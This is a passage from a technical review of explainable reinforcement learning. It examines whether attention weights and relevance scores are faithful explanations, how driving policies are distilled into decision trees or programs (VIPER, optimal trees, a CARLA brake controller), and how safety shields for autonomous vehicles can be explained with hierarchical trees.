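Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed a simpler check, in which all the attention weights are fixed at the same value and the model is retrained. On a task of sorting news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights hardly mattered for this task, so they could not explain much. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the trained weights to a simpler network that handles each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with a rival model's weights, so the trained weights did carry information about the words. But on a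 similar task about anaemia, the network did just as well with the rival model's weights (0.932) as with the trained ones (0.931).

Later work narrowed the dispute without settling it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train rival models with different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) pointed out that we can't tell whether a rival model's weights are deceptive or a second valid explanation unless we know which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

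Jain and Wallace's results suggest why the findings may not apply directly to driving. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A recurrent network spreads information about a word to neighbouring positions before applying attention, so the weight on a position partly reflects the words around it. Leurent and Mercat's network encodes each vehicle separately, which makes it more like the simple network. But the cyclist's weight would still mislead us, because that problem comes from the values rather than the encoding.

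Researchers outside reinforcement learning now test attention weights by intervention more often. *CVTA* (2026), a model that predicts medical measurements, sets the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescales the rest. The squared error rises by 0.0417, while removing the three least attended changes almost nothing. The paper concludes that the weights are faithful, but this procedure measures the last column of the crossing table, so it shows that the variables matter but not what each contributes. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains image models to attend to regions that people have marked, removes and inserts pixels in order of attention and notes that recent work of this kind had not included such tests. *FaithEyes* (2026) still calls attention "only a correlational proxy for reliance" when it reports how a vision-language model distributes its attention.

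### Tests on reinforcement learning agents

Much of the work on reinforcement learning agents interprets attention weights without testing them. Saulières describes an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that gives an agent's position more weight than its velocity throughout an episode. *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024) treats features with high weights as decisive for the policy, mentions the dispute over doing so, and examines how the weights correlate with the distances to other vehicles. This correlation shows what the weights respond to, but not whether the car would act differently if a heavily weighted vehicle were absent.

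*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) set attention weights below a cut-off to zero and reran trained agents on four Atari games. Play did not get worse when the cut-off was at most a tenth of the largest weight. The agents therefore did not need the many regions with tiny weights, and a map of the remaining regions shows roughly where their information came from. The test does not check the order of the larger weights. In the crossing example, a tenth of the largest weight is 0.067, so even the wheelchair user's weight of 0.090 would be kept.

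Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) tested the weights more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*. They trained teams of three, four or five simulated robots on tasks such as getting through a narrow passage. The robots could not sense one another, so they had to exchange messages, which each robot combined using attention. Kailas and colleagues treated the attention weights as an explanation of who influenced whom and ran the removal tests described earlier, once without the messages marked as important and once with only those messages.

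The plain weights left room for improvement, so the researchers added a penalty on their entropy, $-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, during training. Entropy is high when the weights are nearly equal and low when one dominates. In the crossing example it is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three users, and it would fall to 0.11 with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With the penalty, the weights outperformed the study's other two explanation methods on all tasks, with a negligible loss in task performance.

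Part of this gain is arithmetic, because when one message has nearly all the weight, dropping the others can hardly change the output unless their values are enormous. The penalty therefore improves the explanation by simplifying the policy, which is a legitimate way to make it faithful. A simpler policy may be more harmful in traffic, where a car sometimes has to respond to two hazards at once. The robots' results show that weights can be made clearer without reducing performance, but only on three simulated tasks with small teams.

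### How attention changes during training

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* computes its "attention" scores with relevance propagation, the backward attribution method described earlier, rather than taking them from an attention mechanism. For each object on the screen, such as the ball or the paddle, the researchers add up the relevance of its pixels and average the result over 50 fixed frames. Repeating this throughout training shows how the agent comes to rely on different objects. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the network.

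In Breakout, the study compared agents trained with four standard learning algorithms. All of them first shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. In agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which estimate action values and learn from a store of past experience, the bricks' share of relevance later rose to about 60 per cent. It stayed near 20 per cent in agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly.

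The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display affected none of the agents. QR-DQN had scored about the same as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so the weakness could not be seen from its score. The difference in relevance between the algorithms also appeared with three other saliency methods. These results are better evidence than a single heat map because the researchers checked the attribution against the agents' behaviour.

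A second experiment gave Pong an extra ball that earned no reward. Agents still assigned it some relevance, and when they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the worthless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. An engineer could use such a relevance profile to find a distraction that a reward function has not removed.

The third case is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and its agent relied more on information about its own joints than on vision. Since the buttons never moved, the agent could have memorised the movements. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres assigned more relevance to the buttons but performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4. A more direct test would be to move the buttons after training and see whether the original agents miss.

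The method also needs people to label the objects in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that this can hide relations such as distance and velocity. For a car at a crossing, how fast another vehicle is approaching often matters more than which vehicle it is.

### The "Explainable by Design" system

Jaziri and Sassi (2025), in *Explainable by Design*, combine a Q-network, which estimates a value for every action, with three kinds of explanation: an attention mechanism with 12 heads, relevance propagation, and a decision tree up to 12 levels deep. They trained and tested the system on 20,000 simulated episodes, 12,000 with driving scenarios and 8,000 with synthetic sepsis patients. They also recruited 60 clinicians and 60 engineers to use the system through a dashboard that showed the tree, the attention weights and the relevance scores.

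At each training step, the Q-network picks the action, apart from occasional random exploration, and updates its estimates after the environment responds. The procedure then computes the attention weights and relevance scores and refits the tree to the states, actions and scores it has recorded. Because the tree imitates the network and never picks an action, it is a post hoc explanation by the definitions used here, even though Jaziri and Sassi fit it during training and present the system as an alternative to post hoc methods.

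The tree may also be hard to read. Its rules use 128 features that the system extracts from the state, and a rule helps an operator only if someone knows what its features stand for. A tree with 12 levels can also have up to 4,096 endpoints.

Jaziri and Sassi write that the Q-network includes attention, but they list only convolutional and fully connected layers, so the role of attention is unclear. The attention weights help to determine the action only if attention is part of the network rather than running alongside it.

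The baselines were two Q-networks without explanations, a standard one (DQN) and a variant called DDQN, on which the new system builds.

| Measure | New system | DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Driving tasks completed | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| Safe actions, driving | 95.8% | 92.4% |
| Sepsis tasks completed | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Safe actions, sepsis | 92.5% | 89.4% |
| Users' trust (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Users who understood the explanations | 91.3% | 65.7% |
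| Clarity of explanations (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 4.8 |

Jaziri and Sassi describe the lower completion rate, a loss of about 4 per cent, as a trade-off for explainability. But neither relevance propagation nor a tree that only describes the network's behaviour can make the network complete fewer tasks or act more safely. These differences must come from something that changed the Q-network, such as added attention layers, different settings or chance. The paper lists a single random seed, and its breakdown by component covers users' understanding and trust but not the agent's driving performance. Measuring the trade-off would require training the same network several times with and without attention, leaving out the tree and the relevance scores.

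The user study also can't show whether building explanations in works better than adding standard post hoc ones to the same DDQN, because its baselines have no explanations. Oddly, participants gave DDQN's explanations a clarity score of 4.8, even though that system had none.

No one measured faithfulness. Jaziri and Sassi report 90 per cent "rule accuracy" for the tree and 92 per cent "feature alignment" with human reasoning for attention, but define neither. If rule accuracy means agreement with the network, the tree gets the network's action wrong in one decision out of ten. Alignment with human reasoning measures plausibility, not faithfulness, so it is unclear whether the higher trust is desirable.

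There are other reasons to be cautious about the paper. It reports average trust scores of 11 for clinicians and 10 for engineers on a scale that ends at 7. It gives two different sizes for the store of past experience, 500,000 and 1 million. It describes continuous steering, throttle and braking, but its Q-network has one output per action, which requires dividing these controls into discrete steps.

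The finding on speed is more useful, if it holds up. The system took 42 milliseconds on average in the driving tasks, within its target of 50. Going from 8 to 18 attention heads raised the share of users who understood the explanations from 90 to 94 per cent, but also raised the delay from 36 to 50 milliseconds. In the interviews, 88 per cent of participants favoured the decision tree as an explanation and 12 per cent the relevance maps, although the tree had no influence on what the car did.

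## Policies written as decision trees and programs

Most participants in the *Explainable by Design* study preferred the decision tree to the other explanations, although it only imitated the network. If a tree chooses the actions itself, it is the policy, so it should be judged on how well it drives rather than on how faithfully it imitates a network.

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which specifies an action. *SPOT* (2025) points out that people can follow a tree by hand if its depth or number of leaves is limited. Engineers can train a network and copy its policy into a readable form, which is called distillation, or learn the readable form directly. Saulières counts 34 works that use distillation and 54 that use direct learning, but for decision trees alone the counts are 17 and 10.

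### How VIPER copies a network

The simplest way to copy a driving network into a decision tree is to record the network's driving and train the tree to predict its actions. This method, behaviour cloning, fails when the tree's small errors lead to states that the network never visited. If the network always slows down early, a tree that brakes a little late reaches the kerb at a speed for which it has no training data.

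DAgger, an earlier algorithm, fixes this by letting the tree drive and recording what the network would have done in each state. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights for costly mistakes and called the result VIPER:

1. Run the network for several episodes and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Draw a training set from the records, picking states with a probability proportional to their weight.
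3. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time.
4. Run the new tree for several episodes, label every state it reaches with the network's action, and add these states to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the return expected from state $s$ if the network chooses every action, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the action value under the network's policy. The weight is therefore the loss from the worst possible action. Suppose a car meets 100 states of two kinds:

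| State | Number | Value of holding speed | Value of braking | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road clear | 99 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Child in the road | 1 | −294 | 6 | 300 |

A tree with a single leaf takes the same action in every state. If it holds speed, it agrees with the network in 99 states but loses 300 points in the other. If it brakes, it agrees in only one state but loses only 99 points. CART produces the tree that holds speed when the states are unweighted, and the tree that brakes when they are weighted, because the state with the child then makes up about 75 per cent of the training set (300 out of 399). A tree with one test could get both kinds of state right.

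Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which a policy that agrees with the network in all but one state receives no reward, while another that disagrees in almost every state receives nearly the maximum.

One limit of the weights is that they depend on the worst action, even if the tree is unlikely to choose it. If the car could swerve into a wall, every state beside the wall would get a large weight, including those where the tree only has to choose between two gentle speeds. The weights also reflect only what the reward measures, so if the reward leaves out pedestrians, the state with the child gets no extra weight. Some networks don't estimate action values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then measures how unlikely the network is to take an action, not how much return the action would lose.

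In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough for cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such trees explainable but not interpretable, because a computer can list the rules behind any action but a person can't work through the tree.

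### Programs and optimal trees

A policy can also be a short program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. The program computes three scores from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$ and takes the action with the highest score:

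$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:} &\quad 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{coast:} &\quad -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:} &\quad -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $x=-0.5$, the scores for $v=-0.03$ are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the program pushes left. For $v=0.03$ they are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. A reader can work out from three lines of arithmetic that the program pushes the car the way it is already moving, which builds up the swing.

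People can read a policy only if they can understand its inputs. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of pixels. A car driven by such a policy would need a perception network to supply facts such as "somebody is within two metres of the kerb", and that network would still be opaque.

Direct learning is difficult because trees make abrupt decisions. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action at all, so there is no gradient to follow. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore turned the search into an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The solver maximises total reward,

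$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,r(s,a) \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} P(s\mid s',a)\,x_{s',a}$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The constraint makes the visits to each state add up correctly. Further yes-or-no variables choose the tests and the action at each leaf, and they force $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the tree chooses $a$ in $s$. Given enough time, the solver finds the best tree of the permitted size and proves that no better one exists.

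Vos and Verwer found that VIPER did significantly worse than their exact method when trees had to be small. A small tree trained to copy a complicated policy spends some of its tests on states it will never reach. For example, a network may drive through narrow gaps in traffic. Three tests are too few for a tree to identify those gaps, so it might do better to wait for an empty road, but it won't learn to wait by imitating the network. However, the exact method needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

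### A copied brake controller

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, trained a policy to copy a controller that was already readable. In the driving simulator CARLA, a separate module steered the car while one of three policies controlled the brakes. The simplest braked when fixed thresholds were crossed. The reference policy computed risk scores from the distance to the vehicle in front, the time to collision, the closing speed and the density of traffic, then combined them into a braking level between 0 and 1. The third policy learned to copy the reference. None of the three learned from reward, so the study provides evidence about copying a controller but not about reinforcement learning.

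The copy is much harder to read than the original because it adds up the outputs of 350 trees, each up to five levels deep, with as many as 11,200 leaves in total. On held-out data from Town10HD, the simulated town used for training, it explained 97.8 per cent of the variance in the reference policy's braking. However, one of its 14 inputs was the previous brake command, which makes the next one easier to predict. The held-out samples also appear to be random frames from the same drives as the training data, so many of them would be a fraction of a second away from a training frame.

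When the car was in a state that met hand-written conditions for danger, it used the stronger of the copy's braking and the reference policy's braking. This fallback was active in 78.55 per cent of samples in Town10HD but only 0.084 per cent in Town05, a town absent from the copy's training data. To compare the policies, Wang and colleagues trained further models to predict each policy's braking and ranked the inputs by their SHAP scores. The rankings for the copy and the reference had a correlation of 0.85 in Town10HD and 0.28 in Town05. The good match in Town10HD is therefore due in large part to the reference policy's own rule, which was still running inside the copied controller.

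In Town05, where the copy was almost on its own, time to collision mattered much less for the copy than for the reference, and the previous brake command mattered more. A controller that relies on its previous command may brake smoothly but start late when a hazard appears suddenly. When the copy braked there, it braked harder than the reference, at 0.67 on average against 0.50. Part of this difference may come from a gain factor that Wang and colleagues applied to the copy's output.

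Two choices about the training data make these results less reassuring. Wang and colleagues removed frames with collisions, so the 97.8 per cent figure excludes those frames. They also trained the copy only on states that the reference policy had reached, as in behaviour cloning. Because the reference policy is a formula, they could have used DAgger's approach of letting the copy drive and computing the right braking for every state it reached, with almost no extra work.

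### When 99 per cent agreement is not enough

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people can't trust a copy that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time, because they don't know which explanations fall in the other 10 per cent. When the copy drives in place of the model, each disagreement is an action the model would not have taken. At ten decisions per second, 99 per cent agreement still means one disagreement every ten seconds on average.

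Ordinary training tends to concentrate these disagreements in rare states, whereas they would be fairly harmless if spread evenly. In Town05, the reference policy braked in only 3.6 per cent of samples, and emergencies are rarer still. A small tree therefore agrees with the policy more often if it uses a test to handle a common situation rather than an emergency.

Pruning, which removes branches to make a tree smaller, can add to the problem. One common method replaces a branch with a single leaf when nearly all the training samples in it have the same action. It measures how mixed the actions are with $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples with action $k$. A branch with 99 samples of "hold speed" and one of "brake" scores 0.02, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so pruning would probably remove the test that makes the car brake.

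*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) tried a safer method, which removes the branches that the policy visits least, runs the smaller tree, and restores the branches if the reward falls too far. The check matters because some rarely visited branches turned out to be crucial. But it only works for situations that come up in the test runs. If a branch matters once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 1 per cent chance that a test of 100 runs will need it. Engineers should therefore measure agreement separately in dangerous states, which they may have to create on purpose.

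### What a proof about a tree covers

Formal verification can cover states that no test run reaches. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so it divides all possible states into 16 regions with one action each. If engineers also know how the environment responds to each action, they can write "the agent eventually fails" as a set of inequalities. A solver then either finds a starting state that leads to failure or proves that none exists.

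Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a 31-node decision tree, copied from a neural network, that plays a simplified Pong with a single paddle. The tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the copying had introduced the flaw. They added one condition at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in this case, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle also worked. Each check took less than five seconds.

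That proof applies to the repaired tree, not to the network, which may have failures of its own. It also depends on the model of the game. For the full Atari version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues had no such model and could not prove that their 769-node tree never loses. For cart-pole, they used a simplified, linear model of the motion to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

Other checks don't need a model of the environment. In an example from Kohler and colleagues, a solver can check whether a lunar lander's policy ever pushes downwards close to the ground. Engineers could similarly prove that a car's decision tree never keeps the car at a constant speed when the input indicates a pedestrian at the kerb, but they would still not know whether the cameras detect the pedestrian.

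### Does readability cost return?

Ringer and Tokic compared trained networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that copied them. Higher returns are better:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on the easier tasks but earned only about half their return on the two tasks with running and walking robots. On LunarLander, the tree did better than the network it copied. Ringer and Tokic suggest the network may have been overfitted.

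A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read, so the performance lost by making trees readable only shows up in smaller ones. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the network scored about 263. Pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average return from 237 to 206, still above the 200 points that count as solving the task. A tree with 126 leaves scored only 164, but returns varied so much between episodes that the ranking of tree sizes may be partly due to chance.

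Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 copied policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. No form gave the best balance of readability and return on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 numbers. They measured readability by a program's size and running time, which can give different rankings. For example, a large tree takes a long time to read in full but is quick to follow for a single decision.

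Rudin, whose conjecture about opaque models Vouros cites, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, particularly for structured data with meaningful features. She notes that a well-known chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the US defence research agency, was not based on any data, and that comparing CART, from 1984, with a modern neural network is not a fair test of interpretable models. Her evidence comes mostly from predicting events such as reoffending and power failures, where an error does not change the next input, so it doesn't settle whether control tasks require the trade-off. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says that making a model extremely small almost always reduces its accuracy.

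Rudin's objection to CART also applies here, because Ringer and Tokic, and Kohler and colleagues, all used CART to fit their trees. The losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d could come from CART, imitation or the size limit. Bastani and colleagues' much larger tree for the half-cheetah scored 4,014, only 4 per cent below its network's 4,189, although that network was also weaker.

Vos and Verwer's exact method can separate these causes on small problems. In 8 of their 13 environments, the best trees they found with only seven tests performed nearly as well as the best possible policy of any size. Where the solver proves that a tree is optimal for its size, any remaining gap is due to the size limit. But the method can't separate the causes for HalfCheetah, because its continuous states can't be listed one by one.

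## Explaining the shield that blocks unsafe actions

The decision tree that nearly matched its network on the half-cheetah task had 9,757 nodes, far too many to read. Engineers can instead leave the network opaque and explain only the shield, which blocks its dangerous actions. That leaves less to explain, because the shield only has to identify actions that are too risky, not find the most rewarding of the rest.

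*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes two types of shield. A pre-shield removes risky actions before the policy chooses, while a post-shield checks the policy's choice and replaces it if necessary. Engineers can count overrides only with a post-shield, because the policy cannot choose a forbidden action behind a pre-shield.

### Computing the permitted actions

Engineers supply a world model, a safety property, a horizon and a risk threshold. The world model lists states, actions and transition probabilities $P$, but covers only what matters to safety, such as positions and speeds. The property is a statement in temporal logic, a formal language for describing events over time. It might require that the car never causes a conflict. Some researchers have also built shields for group fairness. The horizon $h$ is the number of steps to look ahead, and the threshold $\varepsilon$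 is the highest acceptable probability of breaking the property within those steps.

Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the probability of breaking the property within $h$ steps if the agent takes the safest possible actions. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it leads to, with one step fewer to go:

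$$\text{risk}(s,h)=\min_a\ \text{risk}(s,a,h), \qquad \text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

A state that already breaks the property has a risk of 1. When no steps are left, every other state has a risk of 0, so a computer can start there and work backwards.

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb when the car is 20 metres away, and steps out with probability 0.5. If the car holds its speed, it will then be 5 metres from the pedestrian, where even braking leads to a conflict with probability 0.10. If it brakes straight away, it will arrive slowly, and the probability of a conflict falls to 0.02. The risks at 20 metres are therefore $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$ for holding speed and $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$ for braking. With a threshold of 0.02 and a horizon of two steps, the states fall into four classes:

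| Situation | Risk of holding speed | Risk of braking | Class | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody near the road | 0 | 0 | safe | both |
| Pedestrian at the kerb, 20 m away | 0.05 | 0.01 | critical | brake |
| Pedestrian in the road, 5 m away | 0.30 | 0.10 | dangerous | brake |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 | unsafe | none |

A state is safe if every action stays within the threshold and critical if only some do. It is dangerous if no action does but the property still holds, and unsafe once the property is broken. In a dangerous state, Rieder and colleagues' shield permits only the least risky action. Other designs use a fixed fallback, such as stopping.

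The horizon can change a state's class. With a one-step horizon, holding speed at 20 metres has no risk, because the car can't reach the pedestrian within one step. The shield would permit it, and the car could end up in the dangerous state.

Some shields use a relative limit instead. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes one that permits an action only if its chance of avoiding harm is at least $\lambda$ times that of the safest action. At 20 metres, the chance of avoiding harm is 0.95 for holding speed and 0.99 for braking. The ratio is about 0.96, so a $\lambda$ of 0.97 would block holding speed. A relative limit always permits the safest action, even when that action is risky.

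### A limit per action is not a limit per journey

The shield checks one action at a time and assumes the agent will take the safest actions afterwards, so a threshold of 0.02 does not guarantee that the car will cause a conflict on at most 2 per cent of its journeys. An agent that takes a separate 2 per cent risk at each of ten steps passes every check, but its chance of at least one conflict is $1-0.98^{10}$, about 18 per cent.

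Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how far the probability of failure can exceed the limit such shields are meant to enforce. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, a shield that checked each action separately let a reward-seeking agent fail with probability 0.479. A new shield that accounted for the agent's history kept the probability to 0.010 and still allowed 79 per cent of the agent's actions.

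Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the risk of a whole run and avoid interfering with every policy that already meets the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but an agent that takes it in both always dies. The shield can observe only the room the agent has entered. To stop the second agent, it must block the fatal action in at least one room, which also interferes with an agent that takes the fatal action only in that room and is therefore within the limit.

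This conflict follows from the definitions, so a better algorithm can't remove it. It doesn't arise when the threshold is zero and the horizon is unlimited, because every action the shield permits then leads only to states that also have a risk-free action.

### Three trees for one decision

A shield is usually a large table that lists the permitted actions for each state. Converting the table into a decision tree helps, but the tree can still be large. A car with five actions has 31 possible sets of permitted actions, so a leaf can have any of 31 labels instead of five. Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three trees.

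The first tree classifies the state. Its tests can use basic features, such as speed, or quantities that engineers define, such as the distance to the nearest hazard. The learning algorithm adds tests until the tree classifies every state in the model correctly. In one example, a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. The tree classifies this state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.

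The second tree gives the permitted actions for the states that share a leaf of the first tree. In the illustration, it permits only braking, because the object is less than 5 metres away. At a greater distance, the car could also keep its speed. Safe states don't need a second tree, since the shield permits every action in them.

The third is an execution tree, which shows what could happen if the agent took a blocked action. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5 and then hits the object within two steps, even if it brakes.

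To build an execution tree, the method assumes that the agent takes the blocked action once and the safest actions from then on. It then collects traces, which are sequences of states that end in a violation, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the threshold. A shortest-path algorithm can find the traces in this order if it treats less probable steps as longer distances. Finally, the method combines the traces into a tree by merging their shared beginnings.

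The first tree matches the shield's classification of every state in the model, whereas a decision tree that imitates a network can differ from the network. The first tree may still not match the real road.

### Why the agent may not move north

In Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a grid of slippery tiles and reach a goal without falling into a hole. Each move has a 0.05 probability of sending it in a direction it didn't choose. Rieder and colleagues set the threshold to 0.075 and put no limit on the horizon.

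At position (6, 7), the shield blocks moving north. The execution tree shows traces that start with this move and end in a hole. Their probabilities add up to 0.08, which is above the threshold of 0.075, so together they justify the block. No single trace would be enough, because every fall requires at least one slip, and a slip has a probability of at most 0.05.

The actual risk of moving north may be higher than 0.08, because the method stops adding traces once it passes the threshold. The agent's own risk could also be higher, since it may not take the safest actions after moving north.

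The total exceeds the threshold by only a narrow margin. If the true slip probability were 0.045 and each trace contained one slip, the total would fall to about 0.072, and these traces would no longer justify the block. An operator can check the sum in the tree, but the tree doesn't show where the slip probability came from or why the threshold should be 0.075 rather than 0.1.

The shield also helped agents learn to reach the goal. Agents without it stayed near the start and never learned to get past the holes. A shield can make a good policy easier to find, though it can't raise the best possible return.

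### Highway driving and aircraft taxiing

In the highway task, the car has to keep 20 metres from other vehicles. Rieder and colleagues varied the number of lanes and whether the car could change its speed. In the taxiing task, an aircraft has to stay near the centre line, with a heading error of no more than 20 degrees. Rieder and colleagues modelled this task once with reliable steering and once with slippery ground. The threshold was zero in both tasks.

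| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Average nodes in a second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first model | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
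| Taxiing, second model | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a single tree. In the hardest highway case, this reduces 232,216 entries to 555 nodes. The hierarchy then reduces what an operator has to read to about 102 nodes, with 57 in the first tree and 45 in an average second tree. (The appendix gives slightly under 70 and 36 for the same case, a similar total.) In the easiest cases, the hierarchy saves nothing. With two lanes and a fixed speed, for example, the single tree has 7 nodes and the hierarchy's two trees have 10 in total.

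Averages can also hide a large tree. With two lanes and variable speed, the second trees average 33 nodes because one has 81, while the others are small. An operator who needs the large tree gets an explanation that is much harder to follow.

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work. But a person who wants to understand one decision follows a single path through the tree. If the trees are balanced, a path through the 555-node tree takes about 9 tests, while paths through the 57-node and 45-node trees take about 5 each. The hierarchy would then not shorten the explanation of a single decision, although the operator would learn after about 5 tests whether the situation is critical.

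The number of nodes also depends on the quantities that engineers define. One test in the highway trees combines several features into a single number, the distance that would remain before the car broke the 20-metre rule if it accelerated. For the hardest case, according to the paper, defining another such quantity for some special situations would shrink the tree drastically. The operator would have fewer nodes to read but would need to understand a more complicated test.

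The taxiing trees show an engineer that the shield keeps a larger safety margin when steering is unreliable. With reliable steering, the shield has to intervene once the heading error exceeds 12 degrees, which means from 15 degrees because the aircraft's heading changes in steps of 5. On slippery ground, a steering command can turn the aircraft by 10 degrees instead of 5, and only states with an error of up to 7 degrees can be safe.

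The taxiing results come only from models, because the simulator was closed-source and the researchers could not train an agent in it. The paper also gives the permitted distance from the centre line as 0.8 metres in the main text but 80 decimetres (8 metres) in the appendix. An error like this in the safety property would make the shield enforce the wrong limit, and its trees would still explain that limit accurately.

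In the hardest highway case, computing a second tree took up to 3.6 seconds on average, which is too slow for a moving car. Engineers could compute the trees in advance, since each belongs to a leaf of the first tree, but a driver still wouldn't have time to read one. The trees are better suited to checking a shield before use or investigating an incident.

### Learned risk estimates in xSRL

Many tasks have no reliable world model, or have continuous states that can't fit into a table. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, estimate risk from experience instead. They take a trained policy and fit two further networks, called critics, to records of its behaviour. One estimates the return and the other estimates the cost of safety violations:

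$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\gamma^2c_{t+2}+\dots \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

This differs from the risk in the previous formulas because it assumes that the agent keeps following its own policy. Suppose the car at the crossing would hold its speed again at 5 metres. Ignoring discounting, holding speed at 20 metres then has an estimated risk of $0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.15$. The model-based risk is 0.05, because it assumes that the car will brake. The first figure is better for predicting what this particular car will do, and the second is better for deciding whether it could still recover.

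xSRL displays the estimates in a graph that summarises the whole policy. An earlier method, CAPS, groups similar states into nodes, labels them with descriptions in English, and connects them with the agent's actions. xSRL adds the average estimated return and risk to each node. These averages can hide rare hazards. A node with 99 states at a risk of 0.01 and one at 0.90 has an average of 0.019, below the threshold in the crossing example.

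Engineers can use the graph to find weak points. They force the agent to take harmful actions in the high-risk states, compare the graphs with and without this attack, and then add a shield. If an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the shield replaces the action with one from a separate safety policy. In a simulated navigation task, attacking at a rate of 50 per cent reduced an unprotected agent's safety by about 72 per cent. With AdvExRL, the best of the three protection methods, the attack affected the agent only slightly.

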